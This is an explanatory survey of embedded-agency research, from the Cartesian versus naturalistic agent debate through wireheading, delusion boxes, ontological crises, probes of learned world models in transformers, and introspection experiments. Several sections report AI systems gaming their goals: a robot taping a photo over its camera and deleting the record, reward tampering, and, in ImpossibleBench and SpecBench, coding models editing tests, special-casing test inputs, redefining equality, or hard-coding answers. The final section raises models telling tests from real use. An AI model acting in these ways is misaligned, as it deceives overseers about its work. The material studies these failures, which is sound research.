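The commenter V_V doubted that the difference between Cartesian and naturalistic agents is fundamental. V_V argued that an intelligent agent looks for a model that explains its observations and shows it how to reach its goals. If that model has to include the agent, the agent will learn this, provided it is intelligent enough and survives while learning. V_V thought people had done so, since they start out as intuitive dualists but many come to accept a naturalistic picture, and even those who believe in souls know that drugs and head injuries change how a person thinks.

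V_V gave no evidence that people start out as dualists, though the psychologist Paul Bloom defended a similar view of children in *Descartes' Baby* (2004). Even if people do start that way, their dualism differs from a Cartesian machine's. Bensinger observes in *Bridge Collapse* that anyone can easily imagine a pill that erases memories. Someone who believes in souls can therefore understand the rival view and look at the evidence for it. A machine whose hypotheses concern only the percepts it will receive can't represent the pill's effect on its memory.

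V_V's argument is stronger when the machine's hypotheses are flexible. AIXI, for example, can learn that someone has rewired its arms. But learning changes only the weights of an agent's hypotheses. It doesn't change AIXI's assumption that its later choices will be perfect, because that assumption is part of its choice rule. A capable learner might overcome dualism in its beliefs, but its choice rule would remain dualist unless the agent could also represent and revise that rule.

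V_V also suggested that computable relatives of AIXI, perhaps including Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, could easily represent themselves. The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. However, its designer starts it with axioms that describe its own hardware and software, so it doesn't have to discover that it is part of the world.

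Two readers wondered whether a Cartesian blind spot might make an AI safer. Adele_L imagined a machine that looks for more computing power and destroys itself by reprogramming nearby hardware that is in fact its own. Bensinger thought that such a machine would probably break down before it was useful, and that other developers wouldn't handicap their own machines in the same way. This safeguard would also be unreliable, since nothing ensures that the first thing the machine damages through ignorance will be itself.

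### Two concepts of one property

Philosophers of mind have proposed something similar about people. "Water" and "H₂O" are different concepts, and someone can master both without realising they refer to the same substance.

Brian Loar worked out a version of this idea for conscious experience in *Phenomenal States* (1990). A person can recognise a returning headache without knowing anything about brains, and a neuroscientist who has never had a headache can describe that person's brain state. The two people are using different concepts, and thinking about either concept alone won't lead to the other. Loar argued that both concepts may still pick out the same property, one through recognition and the other through a theory. If he is right, the fact that pain doesn't seem to be a brain state is not evidence that it isn't one.

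David Chalmers, a prominent defender of dualism, replied with a dilemma. He uses C for whatever feature of people's concepts is supposed to explain why experience seems different from anything physical. If we can coherently imagine a person's exact physical duplicate lacking C, physics doesn't fully explain C. If we can't, then a zombie, meaning a physical duplicate that has no experience, also has C. But when a person says "I am having an experience", that person is right and knows it, while a zombie that says the same is wrong. Since both have C, Chalmers concludes that C can't account for what people know about their experiences. Physicalists answer that the person's knowledge differs from the zombie's in this way only if experience is something beyond the physical, which they deny.

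A robot's designer can leave this dispute open, because Chalmers accepts most of what the design requires. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, Chalmers writes that somebody who knew enough about cognitive structure could predict that people would say they feel conscious "in a way that no physical object could be". For Chalmers, what people say about their minds has a physical explanation, and only experience itself lacks one. He could therefore accept premise 1 for a robot without giving up dualism.

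The two positions can even lead to the same predictions. Suppose one robot believes that a certain reading is a charge on its camera chip, and another believes that a law of nature produces the reading whenever the charge is there. Both must know which charges go with which readings to predict their percepts, and the same program could make those predictions for either robot. Both expect a loose wire to change what they see. They can't learn from observation which of them is right, and neither will protect its camera better than the other. A Cartesian agent has no such rule connecting its thoughts to its hardware, so it makes worse predictions than either robot. The case for Bensinger's design therefore depends on how closely an agent ties its thoughts to physical states, and a dualist like Chalmers can tie them as closely as a physicalist does.

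## Goals about the world and goals about the agent's own model

An agent with a detailed model of how its thoughts relate to its hardware can predict how a change to its camera would alter its percepts. Whether it leaves the camera alone depends on its goal. A designer can define that goal over the agent's percepts, the contents of its model, or the world. These definitions can favour different actions even when all the agent's beliefs are correct.

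### A paperclip maker and its camera

Suppose someone tells a robot to make paperclips, and the robot has power left for one job. It can run a machine that makes 100 paperclips with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams and makes none. It can tape a photograph of 1,000 paperclips over its camera lens. Or it can tape up the photograph and delete every record of having done so, and it will later believe that the paperclips are real. The robot understands all this and expects these numbers of paperclips:

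| Job | In the camera image | In the robot's later model | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Tape up the photograph | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape it up and delete the record | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If the robot's goal is to see paperclips, it will see 1,000 with either job that uses the photograph and 90 if it runs the machine. If its goal is for its model to contain paperclips, it will tape up the photograph and delete the record. It will run the machine only if its goal is for the workshop to contain paperclips.

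The robot can't check the number of paperclips independently of its map, so it has to estimate all these numbers with its current map. In one of the last two columns, it estimates how many paperclips there will be, and in the other, how many it will believe there are. A parent who wants her son to be safe makes the same distinction when she refuses a pill that would only make her believe he is.

### Agents that want percepts

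Bensinger calls an agent a preference solipsist if its final goals all concern its own state. AIXI is one, because it maximises a reward that arrives as part of its percepts. Suppose a trainer presses a button, a radio signal reaches a circuit in the robot, and the circuit registers a reward. At first the button and the circuit predict reward equally well. Then the radio fails for a day, and the robot finds that a press without a signal brings no reward. Any such experiment will show that the circuit predicts reward better than the button does, so a robot that learns enough about its own wiring will try to control the circuit directly.

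This is not a mistake by the robot's own standard. Bensinger contrasts it with drug addiction, in which people lose sight of other things they want to pursue. AIXI has no other goals, though its trainer wanted something else.

Ring and Orseau generalized the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program that the box applies to input from the world. The box starts with a program that changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any other.

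An agent that maximises reward can have the box send the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without one. The agent will therefore use the box once

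p > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. Both assumptions favour honest work, so the agent may well start sooner.

Other goals defined over percepts also lead agents to use the box. Take an agent whose goal is to observe some sign of success, and which halves the value of success for each step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can fake the sign in three, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128. An agent whose goal is to predict its percepts correctly will have the box send it monotonous ones. Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent, and only the one whose goal is to learn as much as possible avoids constant use of the box, because a box that runs a program the agent wrote hides the world the agent is trying to learn about.

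The reward maximiser needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can keep observing the world, and it may have a reason to do so. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the maximiser already gets the highest reward at every step and only a change to its code could stop that. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will become harmless once it has taken over its own reward.

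Ring and Orseau offer most of these claims as arguments, not full proofs. The box is an idealisation, since it runs any program the agent gives it and nothing in the world can interfere. A real camera is harder to control. But the arguments don't depend on how the agent predicts its percepts, so a more accurate map won't help, and if anything, an agent that understands its camera better will be better at manipulating what it shows.

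### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy using the example of his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged that they were reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his model of the house and used his percepts only as evidence for the model. If he watched a film that evening, he would see and hear false events, but he would not take them for events in his house.

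Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It first learns a model q from its history h of actions and percepts. It then calculates the utility of that history from the model's hidden states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Here z is one possible series of hidden states, such as paperclips piling up in a workshop, and u_q is how good that series is. The sum weights each series by its probability given the history h. If the robot tapes a photograph over its lens, h includes that action, so a good model assigns almost no probability to 1,000 paperclips existing.

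One of Hibbard's examples, restated here with a lamp, shows why such an agent keeps its camera clear. The lamp picks red or green at random every four minutes. Each minute, the agent predicts the lamp's colour one minute ahead and scores a point if it is right. An agent that watches the lamp is always right for three minutes in four and right half the time in the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 points per minute. The agent could feed its camera any colour, but it would then have to guess the lamp's real colour, and its average would fall to 0.5.

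This depends on the lamp being partly random. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no extra value on looking. He supports his proposal with two examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents.

The agent's model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short later note, gives the example of someone who mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. The note treats this modeling error as a simpler and more basic failure than tampering with one's senses. That is fair, since an inaccurate model endangers an agent with any kind of goal.

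A harder problem is that h, the record from which the model is learned, must be complete. If the robot deletes the record of taping up the photograph, a model learned from what remains will contain 1,000 paperclips. The robot will therefore choose the deletion if it rates plans by the utility it expects to calculate afterwards, but not if it rates them with its current model, which predicts an empty workshop.

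The robot might also change its goal to something easier, such as owning photographs of paperclips. Hibbard proves that his agent won't do this, because it judges the change by its current goal, and a robot that wanted photographs would make fewer paperclips. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. It also assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, which means treating the program as separate from the world.

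A reader of *Bridge Collapse*, Adele_L, asked whether even a Cartesian agent could aim for paperclips in its model of the world. Bensinger agreed that it could, and mentioned a variant of AIXI by Alex Mennen that has preferences over its environment. In Bensinger's story of the two machines, Alice could care about what is on Everett's work tape instead of what arrives on its own input tape. But Bensinger doubted that this would stop Alice from tampering with its camera. The camera is part of what Everett's tape represents, and Alice doesn't think of its own percepts as physical events. It might therefore treat altering the camera as a "godlike way of editing reality" and believe that doing so creates thousands of real paperclips.

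If the photograph shows 1,000 paperclips and the robot expects 90 from the machine, it will choose the photograph as long as it thinks there is more than a 9% chance that putting up the photograph creates the paperclips shown. Experience could lower that probability. If the robot has covered its lens before and later found everything still in place, the shortest program that explains its percepts will probably be one in which objects still exist when unseen. But if the photograph stays up for good, the camera will never show the robot that it was wrong. Bensinger presented this as a worry, not a result, and admitted that he didn't understand the mistakes of Cartesian agents well enough to predict them.

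### When the map is replaced

Defining goals over percepts has one advantage, since the set of possible percepts stays the same however much the agent's theories change. A goal written in the terms of a theory, however, can lose its meaning when the agent adopts a better theory. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model allows for. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum theory that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal.

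De Blanc's remedy is to translate the states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old goal. If U is the old utility function and φ the translation, the agent gives a new state x the utility U(φ(x)). A new state may correspond only roughly to an old one, so φ gives a probability for each old state, and U(φ(x)) is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

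To find φ, de Blanc also uses a translation in the other direction and measures how well each model can simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, working out an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also agree on what the agent would see. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. He then has a computer search for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

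He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the search matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matches the second new cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third, and it splits the middle cell almost evenly between those two old cells. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, as most people would expect.

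The goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, De Blanc's translation would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell a utility of 0.496, so the agent would stand in the fourth. The old third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits the fourth cell and the second fits the middle cell. The programmers may have meant either, and the two models don't show which.

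De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes unmanageable when that number is large. He wrote the paper to get other people to work on the problem.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, treats translation as one part of a larger task. Solomonoff and Hutter each posed a precise problem by stating which environments an agent might face, how to score the agent in each one, and how much weight each environment gets. Soares wants an equally precise problem for an agent that must learn about, and achieve goals in, the universe that computes it. He finds all three parts unsettled. The environments should be those that contain the agent's algorithm, but nobody has a good definition of "contain". For scoring, it is unclear whether an agent should do better for building new sensors or for making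 its surroundings easier to predict. For the weights, nobody knows how to measure the simplicity of a possible reality.

He uses a game to show why Hutter's version of the problem isn't enough. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one, or take all ten by cracking the box, which requires an enormous calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent might therefore get ten prizes, one or none, depending on how much heat its own thinking gives off. In Hutter's problem the environment receives only the agent's actions, not this heat, so no environment can represent the game.

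Soares also argues that designers can't express most goals through observations. An agent that gets its reward from smiling faces on a video feed can put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Better sensors only make the trick harder, and the agent will pursue the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. He gives the real example of a search program that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used in 2002 to try to design an oscillating circuit. The program instead produced a radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

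The score has to depend on what happens in the world, and someone has to find the relevant things in a description of it. Soares chooses a goal that seems as objective as possible, which is to make as much diamond as possible. The score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Paperclips would be harder to count, since people would disagree about whether a bent one counts. But even with diamond, if the description of the world is a computer program, nothing in its code need be labelled as an atom. A good model of a world with diamonds in it should contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and have many borderline cases. Soares calls finding it ontology identification and considers the problem unsolved.

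### Values that refer to people's own models

Programmers at least know what they meant by "diamond". But if an AI is to pursue whatever a person values, its goal refers to things in that person's map. Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, where he models a person as a Bayesian agent whose values depend on latent variables, quantities that a model infers rather than observes directly. The trees and other people that a person cares about are latent variables, because the eye receives only light.

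People want things to be as they wish, not merely to seem so. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is happy, even though they will never find out. Judging the AI's success by the world instead of by the person's estimate seems right in this case, but it gives no answer when the wish is about something that doesn't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world settles whether the AI has succeeded.

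The AI's predictions may therefore be wrong if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on. This is much like de Blanc's crisis, except that the old model is in someone else's head and the AI can't read it directly.

Wentworth shows how an AI can go wrong if it simply asks people what they prefer. Suppose it shows someone pictures from possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. In one world, a mass killing is taking place in a distant country, and one picture in a hundred shows some trace of it. If the AI shows 20 pictures from that world, there is about an 82% chance (0.99^20) that none shows a trace of the killing, so the person will usually rank that world as high as an otherwise identical one without the killing. When a trace does appear and the ranking drops, the AI may learn only that people dislike seeing such things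 in the news.

Asking people to rank the AI's plans doesn't solve the problem either. They may not foresee what a plan would do, and their model of the world may lack the concepts to describe it, as a medieval farmer's lacked the concept of genetic engineering. Watching how people behave reveals nothing about how much they value things their choices can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

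Wentworth thinks there is hope for some cases. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and a very different mind could notice it, because examining one tree helps to predict the next. His later work on natural latents gives conditions under which two models must share a variable, and values that depend on such variables should be easier to translate. The ghost example remains unresolved. A person who stops believing in ghosts may stop wanting them to be happy, or may decide that the wish was really to honour the dead, and an AI that has to choose on the person's behalf needs to know which.

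### Passing the test without doing the task

A language model has no line of code that states its goal, so nobody can look up which kind of goal it has. Researchers can, however, give it a task where doing what was asked and getting a high score require different actions, and see which it does.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, did this with programming. They took tasks from two established collections: LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (faults in real software projects). Each task has a written specification and a set of automatic tests, which the researchers changed to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, a test that had required a function to return 4 might now require 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test required 4 and another required 5 for the same input. No program that followed the specification could pass,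 so every pass counted as cheating. For SWE-bench, they also removed any altered task whose tests passed with the original solution or with the code left unchanged.

The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the specification. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

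Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. Some redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

Such behaviour need not come from confusing map and territory. A program that gives a special answer to one test and the normal answer everywhere else treats the test and the task differently, which would be odd if the model had mistaken one for the other. The effects of the instructions also suggest this. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing from loose to strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the instructions were already strict, Zhong and colleagues gave the models the option to stop and hand a faulty task to a human. Cheating fell from 54%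 to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, which suggests that the models could often detect the contradiction. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, so the evidence is weaker for that model.

Training is a simpler explanation. Developers reward coding models when their programs pass tests, and Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that models learn such shortcuts in training environments that leak the answers. Such a model could accurately represent the difference between the test and the task and still aim to pass the test.

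Failing the task while passing the tests can also be a sign of limited skill. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave newer coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if some of them were trying to build the whole system and couldn't. But lack of skill doesn't explain every case. One agent that had to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, produced 2,900 lines that looked up the memorised test inputs in a table.

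## Whether trained AI systems model the world and themselves

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little so that the network makes better predictions. Any map the network holds is learned this way rather than written by hand, and it must lie in the weights and in the activations, the numbers the network computes from each input. Flint asked how anyone could find knowledge inside a robot vacuum. Researchers face the same question about neural networks, even though they can read every weight and activation.

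Researchers usually call an AI system's internal map a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since people use it for video generators, simulators and much else. Some use it to mean a representation of the current state, such as where the discs are on a board. Others also require knowledge of what each action would lead to. In either sense, a world model can leave out most of the world, as a walker's map leaves out the bedrock.

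### A board learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, on 20 million random legal games. They gave it only lists of squares, such as C4, with no board, rules or colours. After training, its top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

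Memorization can't explain the model's low error rate. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe reading an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

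A simpler probe, which could only compute a weighted sum of the activations, never got its error below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black, and simple probes work well on the same network when they are trained to detect this.

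A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one disc differently, then let the network continue. Its new predictions fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had kept its original predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce. Because this experiment changed the network's map while keeping the game the same, it gives more direct evidence that the network uses its map than the go-kart experiment did by changing the road.

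### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can choose legal moves without having learned much about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand. Picking columns at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

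The main experiment trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, northeast". The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. A probe also correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a correct map should treat the two routes alike. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

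A street map drawn from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from routes on the real map, with errors added at the same rate as the network's, looked much more like Manhattan.

The weakness showed when the shortest-route network had to handle detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced about one turn in a hundred with a random legal one, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. With one turn in ten replaced, it fell to 8%. They concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the street map.

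Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different verdict. They found a distinct pattern of activations for each intersection. To check that the network used these patterns, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's current position and added the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have reached the destination from that intersection. It did so in 8% of trials when they added the pattern for a random intersection instead, and in none when they left the activations unchanged. The activations also encoded most of the streets, since a probe could work out from them which intersection came next for 89% of legal moves.

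The network also had a pattern that encoded the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this pattern, the network still made legal turns but did much worse at reaching distant destinations.

The network produced bad routes despite its good map because the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of its activations and overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is. This happens mainly when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test.

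The network represented the streets correctly but repeatedly lost track of its position, much like the robots that had a perfect plan of their hotel. A map reconstructed from the network's routes will show each of these mistakes as a false street. The strict test with two routes misleads in a similar way. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, but in every pair the network's activations correctly showed that both routes had reached the same intersection.

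Many of the mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. Confusing two of these intersections still sends the taxi down a street that exists.

This defence has two limits. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on their detour test rose only from 63% to 72%. The defence also covers only the network trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, which gave the most efficient directions, the researchers could reliably identify just 13% of intersections, so the older verdict still looks right for that network. Shortest routes may show too few of the ways to arrive at a corner, but the random-walk network also had about thirty times as many routes to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the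 cause.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that on the same taxi routes, adding layers (successive stages of calculation) improved results substantially, while widening each layer hardly helped.

### Whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that grows with the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance:

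F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has taken the second step. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

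They then trained the network further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet, and tested it on cases it hadn't seen. A network that could use Newton's law should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers had a computer search for the formula that best described its predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five formulas leave out the distance between planet and sun. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

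The same study tested whether networks trained on Othello could reconstruct the board. They often got discs wrong, but their errors left the same moves legal as on the real board. Training had rewarded the networks for legal moves, and they had learned enough about the board to make them.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the trouble with the orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies beside bin 3,501. It learned the arrangement only roughly, so it couldn't measure distances well enough to find a law about them. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise in training so that the network learned to handle its own small errors.

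The model then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse (R² about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). With only the last two, they encoded the force (about 0.999) better than the shape of the ellipse (about 0.9).

Two positions are enough because of how Newton's law works over a short time Δt:

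next ≈ 2 × now − previous + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the sun's pull. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), the planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step earlier, Δt is 0.2, and the pull at this distance is 1. The next position is then (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is on the same circle around the sun. A network that is given all the past positions can instead fit a curve to them and follow it.

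The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because noise disturbed it less. Liu and colleagues nevertheless regard it as a mere curve-fitter. That seems harsh, since a planet alone with its sun does move in an ellipse, and the network's map of it is correct. But the map covers few cases. If a second star passed by, the orbit would stop being an ellipse, while Newton's law would still apply to each pull. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the network that encodes forces could handle such unfamiliar cases.

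The researchers also knew the answer in advance. They tried two positions because Newton's law needs two, and they looked for forces because they knew forces mattered. Someone studying a network trained on a subject without a known theory would have neither clue.

### What success at long goals implies

All these networks predict sequences, but an agent also has to act. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent could act without any inner model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have such a model if it succeeds at a wide enough range of long goals.

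Their environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to others with probabilities that never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in. From any state, some series of actions can lead to any other. A goal is a list of up to n things to bring about in order, or a choice between such lists. The agent's chance of reaching any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can watch what the agent does when given different goals can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

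√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7, and someone who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than k times. Red succeeds with probability 0.65 if k is 6, and green succeeds with probability 0.62 if k is 7. The best robot therefore switches from red to green when k rises from 6 to 7, and the person can infer from the switch that the door opens about seven times in ten. A less reliable robot may switch a little too early or too late.

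With a δ of 0.1, the estimate for the door is within 0.07 of the truth for goals of up to 101 steps, but could be off by as much as 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps. For an event that happens one time in a thousand, the error at 101 steps could be about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable and know almost nothing about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it is good only at goals it must reach with its next step.

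An experiment tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The models recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

Real agents often choose at random and see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a δ below one half and gives a somewhat worse estimate.

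The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a map. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. Researchers have to intervene inside the agent to show that, as they did with the Othello and taxi models.

The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also rules out the agent's death, since a destroyed agent cannot return to an earlier state. The states don't include the agent's own machinery either. The theorem is therefore about a Cartesian agent, one separate from its environment, and it leaves open whether a capable agent models itself.

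### Reports of planted thoughts

A language model's descriptions of its own thinking are weak evidence that it represents that thinking, because it may be imitating the many people who describe theirs in its training text. Even an accurate description may be learned by rote. For example, a model can say that it is a transformer because its developers trained it to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a self-description as introspection only if it is accurate and would have been different had the internal state been different.

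Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he could put a known state inside a model and ask the model about it. He recorded a model's activations as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. He used the difference as a pattern for "all caps". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. In the example he prints, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it detected what seemed to be an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting. When he did not add the pattern, the model reported no injected thought.

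Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best layer and strength. Other models did so less often.

Opus 4.1 reported the injection at once, before its text contained any clue to it, so the report must have depended on something internal. A model that keeps writing about the sea could instead guess from its own words that someone has planted that concept in it.

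It is harder to rule out that the model's report is true by accident. If a pattern for "love" simply makes the word "love" more likely, a model that begins "I am thinking about" will finish with "love". Lindsey's question partly guards against this because the model must first report whether it notices anything unusual, and making one word more likely doesn't answer that. But two shallow mechanisms could together produce a correct report, one by registering that the activations are abnormal in some way and the other by making the planted word more likely. Lindsey accepts that the mechanisms could be narrow, and says that he hasn't directly shown that the model represents its own state as a state.

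In another experiment, which didn't ask the model to introspect, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model's account of what it had meant depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This is a better sign of a self-model than the first experiment, because the model used the information for an ordinary purpose, telling its own words from someone else's.

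Lindsey also told models to think about a subject, such as aquariums, while copying out an unrelated sentence. The pattern for aquariums rose above its normal level. It also rose when he told them not to think about aquariums, but by less. This happened in every model he tested, including those that were poor at reporting planted thoughts.

A model's statements can also change while its representations stay mostly the same. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in these exercises, and versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less did better. A denial may therefore reflect how developers taught a model to talk about itself, and so may the colourful details in a positive answer. For example, Opus 4.1 described the planted thought as overly intense, but Lindsey warns that researchers can check only whether the model detected the thought and named it correctly.

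A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half the trials are controls. The controls help expose guessing, because a model that said yes at random half the time would seem to detect half the planted thoughts but would also report one in half the controls. The study scores separately whether the model detects a thought, whether it both detects and correctly names it, and whether it can name it when pressed. A model that failed the first test and passed the last would hold information about its own state that it reports only when pressed.

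Even in the best result, the model succeeded in only one of every five attempts, under conditions that no model meets in ordinary use. This shows that a model's statements about itself can sometimes depend on the state they describe, but not that they usually do. A person who asks a model why it gave an answer can't tell from the reply alone whether it depends on the state it describes.

### Telling a test from real use

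Language models are run both in tests and by real users, and a model can receive the same input in either setting. Whether it is being tested or used is a question of self-location. The question matters to developers because a safety test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings.

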